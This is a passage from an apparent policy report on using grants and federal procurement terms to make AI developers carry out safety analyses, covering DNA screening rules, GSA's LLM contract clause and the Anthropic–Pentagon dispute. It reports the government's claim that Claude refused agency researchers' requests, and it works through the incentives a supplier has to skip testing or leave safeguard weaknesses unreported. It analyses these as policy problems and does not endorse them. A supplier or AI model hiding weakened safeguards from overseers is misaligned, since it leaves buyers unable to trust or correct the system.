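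Any gain in safety had to come from suppliers that weren't already screening orders. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, a supplier who wants compulsory rules, says that screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win the business. Established suppliers would benefit commercially if the law forced cheaper rivals to match their costs, but that doesn't make his account wrong. AI developers also compete with rivals that may win business by skipping safety analyses.

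### Whether the condition took effect

The framework's start date slipped from October 2024 to 26 April 2025, and nine days later the executive order on biological research directed agencies to revise or replace the framework. No replacement appeared for 18 months, and the old framework nominally stayed in force. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, October 2026) reported that suppliers faced a stricter standard on 13 October without the guidance that officials had promised. No agency appears to have published how many grants carried the condition or whether anybody broke it, so its effect on suppliers is unknown.

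On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the replacement. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from a non-profit security organisation, sets out the main differences:

| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| How a supplier qualifies | It attests that it complies | It obtains certification and uses a screening tool that NIST has verified |
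| Who checks | No routine outside check | NIST tests screening tools and suppliers |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers asked to report them | Screening tools also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities |

Buyers who break the rule can lose funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities will want to police their own purchasing. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

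Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have enough money to do so much work in so little time (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*). NIST's duties depend on available funding, so the checks could shrink even if the rule stays in force.

### The customers who matter most

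Someone who wants DNA for an attack is unlikely to buy it with a federal grant, so restricting grant-holders' purchases does little to reduce the danger directly. The restriction helps if suppliers that want federally funded customers also screen everyone else, which the new policy encourages but does not require.

Whether a DNA supplier screens its orders can depend on how many come from federally funded buyers. Suppose a supplier takes 10,000 orders a year and earns $50 on each before the cost of screening. Screening costs $60,000 a year for staff and software, plus $5 an order. If federally funded buyers place 4,000 of the orders, they bring in $200,000 and cost $80,000 to screen, so the supplier screens them. Screening the other 6,000 would cost another $30,000 and win no federal business. The supplier will do it if separating the two groups of customers would cost more than that, or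 if it cares enough about its reputation. If federally funded buyers place only 500 orders, they bring in $25,000 and cost $62,500 to screen, so the supplier gives up their business and screens no orders.

The condition may have more influence abroad. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the US market, even without a treaty. But the suppliers least interested in that market would again be the last to change.

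Congress could close the gap by regulating the suppliers. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would have the Secretary of Commerce require them to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a House bill and pass the result early in its next term. A law would also be harder to undo than executive policy, which has changed course twice since 2024.

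### The same method for AI models

A funder could apply the method used for DNA orders to AI by letting universities, hospitals and small companies spend grant money only on models whose developers have carried out a safety analysis. Grant recipients would only have to check a list of those models, so they would not need the skill to judge the analyses. A developer that took no government grants or contracts would still face the condition through its grant-funded customers.

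The benefit might spread to private customers more easily than it does with DNA. A DNA supplier pays to screen each order, so it saves money by screening only some customers. An analysis of an AI model costs about the same whether ten people use the model or ten million, so a developer that does one for publicly funded users has already done much of the analysis its other users need. But the developer could offer researchers a separate version and analyse only that, as some hospitals did with their record systems.

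Compliance would be harder to check for AI developers than for DNA suppliers. NIST can test a DNA screening tool by sending it trial orders and counting its mistakes, but it has no comparable test for whether a developer looked hard enough for dangers in a new model. A list of approved models could therefore show only which developers were willing to sign an attestation, a risk the 2024 framework also ran with DNA suppliers.

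Free AI models are another difficulty because researchers can download them without dealing with a seller. The White House exempted free software from its own attestation rule for that reason. If a funder exempted free AI models, researchers might switch to ones that nobody had analysed, but barring free models would take away tools that many laboratories rely on.

A supplier's refusal to take part could also harm researchers who use AI models more than those who buy DNA. A laboratory can usually find another company to make the same piece of DNA, but the most capable AI models come from a few developers and are not interchangeable. If one of those developers declined to provide an analysis, the funder would have to cut its researchers off from the model or grant them waivers, and every waiver would give the developer less reason to comply.

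## What US government contracts now require of AI suppliers

The government can also put conditions on AI developers directly, because it buys their products. Since 2024 the White House has issued three memos on how agencies should buy AI. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates many of the contracts that agencies buy through, and its contract clause on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, took effect in October 2026. The memos and the clause mostly require suppliers to provide existing documents, give notice when something changes or goes wrong, and handle government data carefully.

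### Three White House memos

OMB's memo M-24-18 (2024) tied purchases of AI to risk practices agencies already had to follow. Before using AI in ways that could affect people's rights or safety, an agency had to assess the likely impact and test the system. M-24-18 covered how agencies would get the information they needed for this from suppliers.

The buyer therefore did the analysis. This makes sense for many harms, because the same model can be harmless when it summarises minutes and dangerous when it sorts benefit claims, and only the agency knows how it plans to use the model. But an agency assesses only its own use, so it has little reason to check whether the model could help a stranger write malicious code. A supplier that only answers the agency's questions need not check this either.

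In April 2025 OMB replaced that memo with M-25-22, which left the agency responsible for the analysis. The new memo gave more attention to American-made AI and to the danger of depending on one vendor. GSA's clause reflects the concern about vendor dependence in its rules on exporting and deleting data, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026).

M-26-04 (December 2025) concerns "unbiased" models, meaning models that give truthful and politically neutral answers. Agencies are to obtain the supplier's acceptable use policy and a model card or system card, and they may also request evaluation results. Because a system card usually covers risks and safeguards, this is the closest any of the three memos comes to requiring a safety analysis from a supplier. But agencies want the card as evidence of neutrality, and one with a single thin paragraph on misuse would serve that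 purpose as well as a thorough one.

The request also adds little for frontier developers, which already publish such cards. It could do more at a smaller supplier that had never written one, though that supplier would have good reason to write the shortest card the agency would accept.

### How GSA's clause changed during 2026

GSA released a first draft of its clause in March 2026, a second on 17 June and the final version on 28 September. Suppliers objected strongly to the first draft and sent many of the more than 75 comments on the second.

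| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | All contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Any in which an LLM would process government data | Those in which an LLM is a material feature and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| Foreign components | Banned | Ban removed | Suppliers must use US systems as far as possible |
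| Political neutrality | "Unbiased AI principles" | Detailed duties, including a ban on building in partisan bias | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Suppliers further down the chain | The main contractor answers for its service providers | Separate clauses for four roles, such as developer and integrator | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Incidents to report | Within 72 hours | Any affecting a contractor or outside firm that handles government data | Those that affect the LLM and may affect government data |

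Mondaq (2026) has the fullest comparison of the last two versions, and GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is the March draft itself. In March GSA also proposed an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI for any lawful government purpose (ExecutiveGov, *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs*, 2026). At the time, the Defense Department was in a dispute with the developer Anthropic over similar wording (Burr & Forman, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). GSA narrowed the licence in June.

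The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of companies that sell to the government, objected to the March draft, arguing that needless burdens drive companies out of the federal market and leave the government "less, not more, secure". By August its objections were more specific. Its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) called the June draft's "processed by" test ambiguous and too broad, and GSA then dropped the test. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence but asked for a phased start and said that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could not meet the duties meant to pass down to them. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected, partly because the draft might have excluded open-source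 AI.

Most of these arguments were about ownership, cost and scope, but some of the changes affect safety. The March draft would have made suppliers disclose how they had trained a model and what its limitations were. A supplier can hardly list a model's limitations honestly without looking for them, though the list itself is not a safety analysis. In June GSA added an exception for trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause requires documentation where compliance depends on how the agency sets up the LLM, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). An agency can use these documents to configure a product correctly, but they need not describe the product's dangers.

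In June, GSA also removed the March draft's ban on AI systems refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's own policies, according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). This helped safety because, under the earlier wording, a developer that found a dangerous use and trained its model to refuse it might have broken its contract.

### Which contracts the clause reaches

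The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 for new GSA solicitations. It doesn't apply when a contractor uses an LLM only in its own back office, or when the LLM is incidental to the product. Officials may add it to an existing contract only "with appropriate consideration" (GSA, 2026), which normally means the government has to give the supplier something in return. An update scheduled for 6 November was due to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's large catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts.

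GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to its buying rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking and lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulations. GSA has promised a rulemaking with public comment but has given no date. Until the clause is in the regulations, GSA can withdraw it as easily as OMB withdrew the software attestations.

The deviation is also part of a programme to shorten procurement rules. Under a 2025 executive order and OMB's guidance on it, agencies must minimise rules that are not based on a statute or executive order, not essential to sound procurement and not consistent with the government's new model text. A duty to analyse harm to people outside the government would be hard to justify under these criteria unless Congress or the president asked for it.

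### Analyses, documents and reports

Much of the clause concerns how suppliers handle data. For example, they must keep government data separate from other customers' data, must not train models on it without permission, and must delete it when the contract ends. The duties that would give the government information about a supplier or its model fall into three groups.

| Kind of duty | What the supplier must do | Deadline |
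|---|---|---|
| New analysis | Use best efforts to investigate subcontractors that handle government data | When choosing and overseeing them |
| New analysis | Investigate and disclose whether anyone modified the LLM for a foreign government | None reported |
| Existing document | Show compliance with subcontractors' attestations and papers from earlier audits | None reported |
| Existing document | Provide guidance on setting up the LLM so that it meets the clause | None reported |
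| Existing document | Provide a summary of the steps the system records as it works | None reported |
| Report | Announce a material change, such as a replacement LLM | 30 days beforehand |
| Report | Announce that a model's provider is retiring it | 5 business days after the provider's notice |
| Report | Disclose a change that weakens safeguards | 7 calendar days |
| Report | Disclose a material violation of the clause | 72 hours after learning of it |
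| Report | Disclose a security incident that may affect government data | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates |

The two new analyses are about the supply chain. A contractor has to find out whether its subcontractors can protect government data and whether a foreign government has influenced the model. Neither analysis requires the contractor to study how the model could harm anyone.

Investigating subcontractors may also involve little new work. According to Legal 500, a contractor can show it has done this with the subcontractors' attestations and existing documents, such as those from FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services. A diligent contractor would read the documents and ask questions, but a contractor could also comply on paper by filing them unread.

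The summary of recorded steps is more useful. MeriTalk reports that when a system reasons in stages, searches for information or takes actions, it must give the agency a summary of the steps it records. The summary does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning. Agency staff could use these summaries to work out why a system had given a bad answer, but they would have to do that analysis themselves.

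The clause defines incidents narrowly, by their effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. A leak of tax records counts, but a chatbot giving a veteran dangerous medical advice probably does not, because the data are intact. A contractor that has sent much the same report under other federal cybersecurity rules can send the contracting officer a copy. This confirms that GSA modelled the reporting requirement on network security.

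The clause could even make some safety work harder. Suppliers may not use government data to train or improve their models unless the contract expressly allows it. This protects the public's records, but if a developer discovers a flaw in its model from an agency's conversations, it may need permission to use those conversations to fix it.

### The seven-day notice

The duty most relevant to safety covers changes to a model after the government has bought it. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the contractor has seven calendar days to notify the government of a material change that increases bias in the model's answers, reduces its safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes it less accurate.

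A supplier can give this notice reliably only if it measures its safeguards before and after each update. The clause therefore creates some reason to test, and would be the first of these federal terms to do so for a model in use. But the supplier must report only changes that weakened its safeguards. It does not have to tell the agency how safe the model was at the start, so it would not have to report safeguards that were weak from the beginning.

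Agencies would also want earlier notice than the deadline gives them. A supplier must give 30 days' warning before replacing one LLM with another, but it can weaken an LLM's safeguards first and report the change a week later. Legal 500 mentions separate rules for emergency changes, which a supplier may need to repair a fault quickly.

Suppliers can also lose revenue by reporting faults. Suppose, using invented figures, that a supplier earns $10 million a year from an agency and is about to release an update that has a one in ten chance of weakening a safeguard. Testing costs $200,000. If the supplier finds a fault after release and reports it, the agency stops using the model one time in four. Testing and reporting then cost the supplier $450,000 on average (200,000 + 0.1 × 0.25 × 10 million).

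If the supplier does not test, it loses the contract only if the government discovers the fault itself. With a one in ten chance of a fault and a one in five chance of discovery, the average loss on a $10 million contract is $200,000, so not testing is cheaper. Testing becomes the cheaper choice only when the chance of discovery exceeds 45 per cent.

Testing makes more financial sense if the supplier does it before release and can repair a fault for $500,000. The average cost is then $250,000, and testing pays once the chance of discovery exceeds 25 per cent. A supplier that tests early has nothing to report, because it never releases the weakened version. The notice rule therefore works best on companies that already test before release, as many frontier developers do. They also have other customers to satisfy and reputations to protect, which the calculation leaves out.

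A company that avoids testing also runs little legal risk under the rule on violations, because the 72-hour period starts only when the company has actual knowledge of one. A company that tests, finds a fault and hides it faces much greater legal risk. The exposure cost d from the first section therefore falls mainly on suppliers that test.

### The government's right to run its own tests

The clause lets the government run its own automated tests of the LLM, which can raise the chance of discovering problems. It may test for safety, truthfulness, bias, unsolicited ideological content or anything else it chooses, according to Will. This right remained in the clause after both rounds of comments. The March draft also provided for government benchmarking and did not require officials to disclose their methods, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure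 and Use Rights Requirements* (2026).

Testing by the customer avoids a weakness of the defence programme, in which contractors hired and paid their own assessors. Keeping the methods secret also prevents a supplier from tuning its model to the test questions. But a supplier that fails may not know why, and cannot easily show that the test was wrong.

However, the value of a right to test depends on the testing actually done. The accounts of the final clause mention no schedule, minimum number of tests or duty to publish results. The White House cancelled its similar plan for software suppliers before any testing began. Automated assessments can measure how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed set of prompts, but they reveal little about what a determined expert could get it to produce in a week, and nothing about what the developer already knows about the model.

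The penalty is now broader but less closely tied to performance. The June draft allowed the government to suspend an LLM until the supplier had dealt with its performance problems, while the final clause allows it to suspend use at any time. An agency can therefore act on a bad test result without a long dispute, which strengthens the threat. But a supplier that can lose the work for any reason, or none, gains less by passing the tests. Communities that completed their risk assessments and then lost their BRIC grants were in a similar position.

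GSA also capped a contractor's liability for the cost of shutting the system down if GSA ends an order because of the contractor's failure. The cap is 25 per cent of the order's value, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. It applies to shutdown costs, so it should not limit what the government could recover for a false statement.

### When the supplier did not build the model

Many contractors sell products built on another company's LLM. The contractor is responsible for meeting the clause it signs, but the developer holds most of the information. Legal 500 notes that the contractor may depend on its provider to tell it about system changes, security incidents and foreign modifications.

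In June GSA wanted its requirements to cover developers by name. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the requirements would apply throughout the supply chain to developers, operators, integrators and service providers, even if they had no contract with the government. Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's head of external affairs, replied in a comment, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

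GSA largely accepted this. Duties now pass to a subcontractor only if it helps design, develop, deploy or operate the AI, and only to the extent that it handles government data. A developer that runs its own model for the contractor is covered, because government data pass through its computers. If the contractor downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, these duties don't apply to the developer, because it never handles the data.

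Andrews's principle works for a rule about data, since a company that never holds the records cannot leak them, but it does not work for a rule about dangerous models. The company that trained a model knows the most about what it can do and how its safeguards work, even if that company never sees a government file. A funder that wanted a safety analysis would need to place the obligation on the company that trained the model.

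The final clause still refers to the four roles from the June draft without defining them, and according to Mondaq it is unclear whether GSA will issue new clauses for those roles. If it does, the developer's clause would be the natural place for a duty to analyse risks. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that some suppliers are relieved the wait is over but still worry about how the clause will work in practice.

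### What a developer can do after finding a danger

A safety analysis is useful only if the company can act on it, and federal contract terms restrict some of the obvious ways to do so. GSA's clause overrides a supplier's own policies or terms of service where they conflict. Under GSA's standard terms for suppliers' licence agreements, a supplier may not suspend the government's rights on its own initiative unless the contract allows it, and it needs the government's agreement to any revision that limits those rights.

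Suppose a developer finds in the middle of a contract that its model gives real help to people planning cyberattacks. It could retrain the model to refuse, but would have to work out whether this was a material change that required notice. It could not tighten its use policy for federal customers if that reduced what they had bought. The government has a fair reason for these terms, because an agency cannot plan its work around a supplier that may suddenly change the rules. But the terms lower the value of a finding to the developer, and that value is part of the private benefit b in the formal model.

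### California, the European Union and the cybersecurity blueprint

California issued an order on certifications by AI vendors in 2026. GSA could not easily do the same, because its rules forbid it to require a certification from a bidder or contractor unless a federal statute on certifications allows it. This may help explain why GSA's clause relies on notices and on attestations that contractors collect from their subcontractors. A signed statement by the developer itself would give a prosecutor a specific claim to prove false, as MORSECORP's reported score did.

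The European Union's model contract clauses for public buyers go further than any of the US texts. They require the supplier to have a risk management system, under which it identifies the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them and tests the result. The supplier, rather than the agency, must do this safety analysis, and the buyer can refuse delivery if it is missing.

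Public buyers choose whether to use the clauses. The EU's AI Act makes the same system a legal duty for suppliers of high-risk AI, so the clauses' lasting effect may be to impose that duty earlier and give the buyer its own remedy. The clauses also cover only the product the buyer receives. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model would analyse the tool, but would need the developer's help to say much about the underlying model. There appears to be no published study of the analyses suppliers have written under the clauses.

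In 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that federal procurement rules for cybersecurity could serve as a model for AI. GSA has taken this approach in part. The 72-hour reports, the flow-down rule and the acceptance of FedRAMP papers all come from cybersecurity, and contractors already know how to meet these duties.

GSA left out the self-assessment required of defence contractors, who must score themselves against a published list. The closest AI equivalent of that list is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which sets out how an organisation can identify, measure and reduce the risks of its AI. GSA's clause refers to the framework's appendix, but uses it to list the tasks that bring a subcontractor under the clause. A contractor could meet every duty reported so far without doing the risk analysis that the framework describes.

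Copying the rest of the blueprint would be difficult because the framework is general guidance that companies can't be scored against. A contract term could avoid this problem by requiring only that the developer write down the most serious ways its model could cause harm and what it had tested, and give an official the right to read the document. The term could apply whether or not the developer handles government data. None of the federal texts issued so far contains such a term.

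## How much influence public money has over the largest AI developers

A developer will accept a contract term requiring safety analyses only if it wants the contract enough. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused a term that the Defense Department insisted on and lost its military business. The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, and neither side was asking for a safety analysis, but it is still the best evidence of how a leading developer weighs federal money against its own policies.

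### How the dispute began

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a contract with the department worth up to $200 million, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). Anthropic says it had supported the military since June 2024 and was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks.

The department later sought permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the company in February 2026 to drop the restrictions, and it refused, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report that draws on Reuters and Al Jazeera.

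Hegseth then announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and he signed the determination four days later, on 3 March, under two laws. President Trump told federal agencies in a social media post to "immediately cease" using the company's technology. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reports that the government normally reserves this label for foreign adversaries. The designation requires defence contractors to certify that they are not using Anthropic's models in their Pentagon work, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic argued that contractors could still use Claude in their other work.

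According to Anthropic's share prospectus, the department also suggested that it could use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, to make the company drop its limits. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026), a reposted article, reports this claim from the prospectus.

### The arguments on each side

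The department's main concern was reliability, because commanders cannot plan around a product whose supplier may forbid its use in the middle of an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government told the court that Claude had refused to answer questions from one agency's researchers, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Fortune commentary adds an argument about authority: department policy already restricts autonomous weapons, and nobody lets the arms maker Lockheed dictate how the military chooses targets.

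Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for its negotiating position and its public statements on AI safety. It argued that the law on supply chain risks exists to protect the government, not to penalise suppliers, and that the department had to use the least restrictive means available. In a court filing supporting Anthropic, seventeen former national security officials argued that a proper determination would have identified a specific threat, assessed its consequences, considered alternatives and documented the reasoning before any announcement. These steps are close to the definition of a safety analysis.

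The two sides also disagree about the limits themselves. Anthropic describes two, but Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC on 20 November that the company's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If he is right, the department had a stronger practical reason to look for another supplier than Anthropic's account suggests.

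### Two courts, two laws

Because the department had used two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit), 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
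| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it reacted to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation stands |

The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, found that the department had acted to make a public example of the company. The D.C. Circuit did not reject her reading of the first law but held that the second is broader. It ruled that Anthropic's training methods could constrain military operations even if the company could not alter a model after delivery. It also excused the department's failure to follow the law's procedures as harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the court cited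 Claude's refusals although Anthropic had since resolved them.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged them to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse predicted that the full court would grant it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In the meantime the department can order contractors to remove Claude from its contracts.

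### How a buyer can push against safety

In the earlier cases, the funder always asked for more caution than the recipient would have shown alone, but here the buyer wanted less. Anthropic kept its limits, so the pressure failed, though it may work better on other companies. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling could turn a tool against hostile suppliers into one against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government needs. The former officials warned that developers may avoid adopting safeguards that the department might dislike, but nobody has yet shown that any developer has done so.

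The dispute also gives developers a new reason to avoid writing down what they know. The exposure cost in the first section's model covered leaks, copying and lawsuits, but a customer can also use a candid document against its developer. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump supported the department in court by pointing to Anthropic's own statements about the threats frontier AI poses to the world. A safety analysis that listed the requests a model refuses would also help these opponents.

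Yet the department legitimately needed that list, because an officer who depends on a model should know beforehand when it will refuse. A safety analysis supplied with the contract could have settled some of the argument before anyone relied on the product.

The broad reading of FASCSA might help a cautious agency. The law covers the risk that any person may introduce unwanted functions into a product, so an agency could argue that a developer poses such a risk if it will not explain its model's dangers. No agency appears to have tried this.

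### The contract compared with Anthropic's revenue

The contract was worth up to $200 million. The table below assumes that the department would have spent all of it in a single year, which exaggerates the contract's importance. The 2025 figures come from Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. The run rates, which project a company's recent revenue over a year, come from Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026). The last row uses the third-quarter revenue from Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*.

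| Period | Revenue at an annual rate | $200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025, doubled | $2.3 billion | 8.6% |
| All of 2025 | $4.6 billion | 4.4% |
| Run rate, February 2026 | $14 billion | 1.4% |
| Run rate, early March 2026 | $19 billion | 1.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | $68 billion | 0.3% |

When Anthropic signed, the contract could have added up to $200 million, or nearly a tenth, to its income. By the time the department demanded a change in the terms, that sum was little more than 1 per cent of Anthropic's income, and by the autumn the company was earning that much about every 26 hours. A funder has much more influence over a fast-growing developer at the start, when it usually knows least about which conditions to set.

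Profit is a better guide to what a developer would do to keep such a contract. The blogger thezvi cites an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent for the third quarter in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At that margin, a full year's spending under the contract would bring in $22 million of profit. The company as a whole was earning about $144 million a week on that measure. A condition that delayed a new model would therefore cancel the benefit of the contract if the delay cost Anthropic 15 per cent of one week's profit.

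A condition that required only a written analysis would cost a developer much less than a delay. The developer might accept it for $22 million, provided the analysis did not create a large exposure cost.

### What the revenue figures leave out

The exclusion cost Anthropic more than the contract, because it also affected companies that sell to the military. In court filings, Anthropic's executives estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from the department's own work were at risk, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. They also expected to lose 50 to 100 per cent of revenue from defence contractors and others that depend on the department. Annualised public-sector revenue had grown fourfold between December 2025 and January 2026, according to Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say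 Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*, so the company also lost the chance of further growth.

Anthropic gave these estimates while asking a court for help, so it had reason to make them large. Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued* reports that the company's revenue kept growing after the designation and passed $30 billion a year. Anthropic still says that it has missed out on billions of dollars of business. Even a loss of $2 billion would be 6 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and far larger than the loss of the contract itself.

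The dispute also affected other companies. The design software maker Figma had built AI features on Claude for products it sells to federal agencies. In May it warned investors that the dispute might hurt those sales, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). Businesses that build on a model may therefore press its developer to settle with the government, whether the government is asking for more safety work or fewer limits.

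Effects on reputation are harder to measure. Anthropic's head of public sector told the court that the effect on sales to private customers was "real but incalculable". In its prospectus, the company warned investors that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). But some customers may have liked that Anthropic stood up to the Pentagon, and the two effects can't be separated using the revenue figures.

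The price agencies pay can also be a poor guide to what a contract is worth to the developer. In August 2025 GSA announced deals under which agencies could use OpenAI's and Anthropic's products for $1. A company that charges $1 is hoping for influence, familiarity with its products and later sales, so threatening to withhold payment would not sway it, though threatening to end the deal might.

The government also controls things developers cannot get elsewhere, such as the security clearances their staff need for classified work. A developer that wants to know whether its model gives real help with nuclear weapons needs officials who know the classified facts. An agency could offer that knowledge on condition that the developer fully report its own tests, and the knowledge would also improve the developer's analysis.

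The department also depended on Anthropic, which weakened any threat to stop buying from the company. In June 2026 the department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", according to Fortune (2026). Getting that far had taken more than three months. The military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after talks with the company had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker.

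### What frontier developers already analyse

Public money given on the condition that the largest developers write safety analyses would mostly pay for work they already do. Several publish system cards and let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examine models before release. Reuters' *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (2026) describes the testing agreements as voluntary.

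The law now requires much of the rest, whether or not a developer takes public money. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. By August 2026 three states had passed laws on such frameworks, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger oversight of AI. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to assess and reduce systemic risks.

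That leaves three things that a funding condition could add for these companies:

- **Independence.** California requires a developer to state how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but it does not require the developer to use any. CAISI does test models itself, but its budget of $15 million is too small for reliable testing, according to Third Way, a think tank that favours compulsory vetting. The ceiling of Anthropic's contract was about 13 times as large.
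- **Scope.** The California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A chatbot that gives many people bad medical advice, one at a time, falls outside it.
- **Disclosure.** The EU's law has developers keep technical documentation for officials, and what the public receives in California is a summary.

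Some independent evaluation may happen without a condition on public money. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, even if its rivals do not, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. A purchaser could make the first promise enforceable by writing it into a contract, but could hardly enforce the second with a sum that the company earns in about a day.

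### What developers leave out of published reports

California's law lets developers redact published risk documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

The public safety ground is the easiest to defend. If a report explained which prompts got a model to give instructions for making a pathogen, readers could use the same prompts. The trade secret ground is much broader and can cover the details an outside expert would need to judge the quality of the tests.

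Fear of lawsuits is not on the list, but a reader who sees only a blacked-out paragraph cannot tell whether it was the real reason for the redaction. An official could tell if a contract gave them the right to read the full text.

Military contracts make the problem worse because a developer that tests its model on classified material can withhold the results on grounds of national security. The public knows about Anthropic's limits on use because the company defended them publicly. If a supplier quietly agreed to "all lawful uses" on a classified network, the agreement might not appear in any published report.

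### Safety reviews before federal contracts

In May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the White House to make federal contracts conditional on a safety review. Its president, Brad Carson, set out the plan in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026):

1. The review would apply to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past year, or had at least $500 million in annual AI revenue. Smaller companies would be exempt.
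2. CAISI and its parent agency, NIST, would write the test methods and the disclosure formats.
3. Officials would test each model before release for cyberattack and weapons capabilities, and possibly for others, such as evading human oversight.
4. A developer would need to complete the evaluation and receive a "greenlight" for release before it could hold federal contracts.

The plan would make testing more independent than any condition discussed so far, because officials would do it and the developer would not choose the tester. Carson also proposed a public catalogue of methods and findings, with exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous material, and audits by the Government Accountability Office, which could examine what was withheld.

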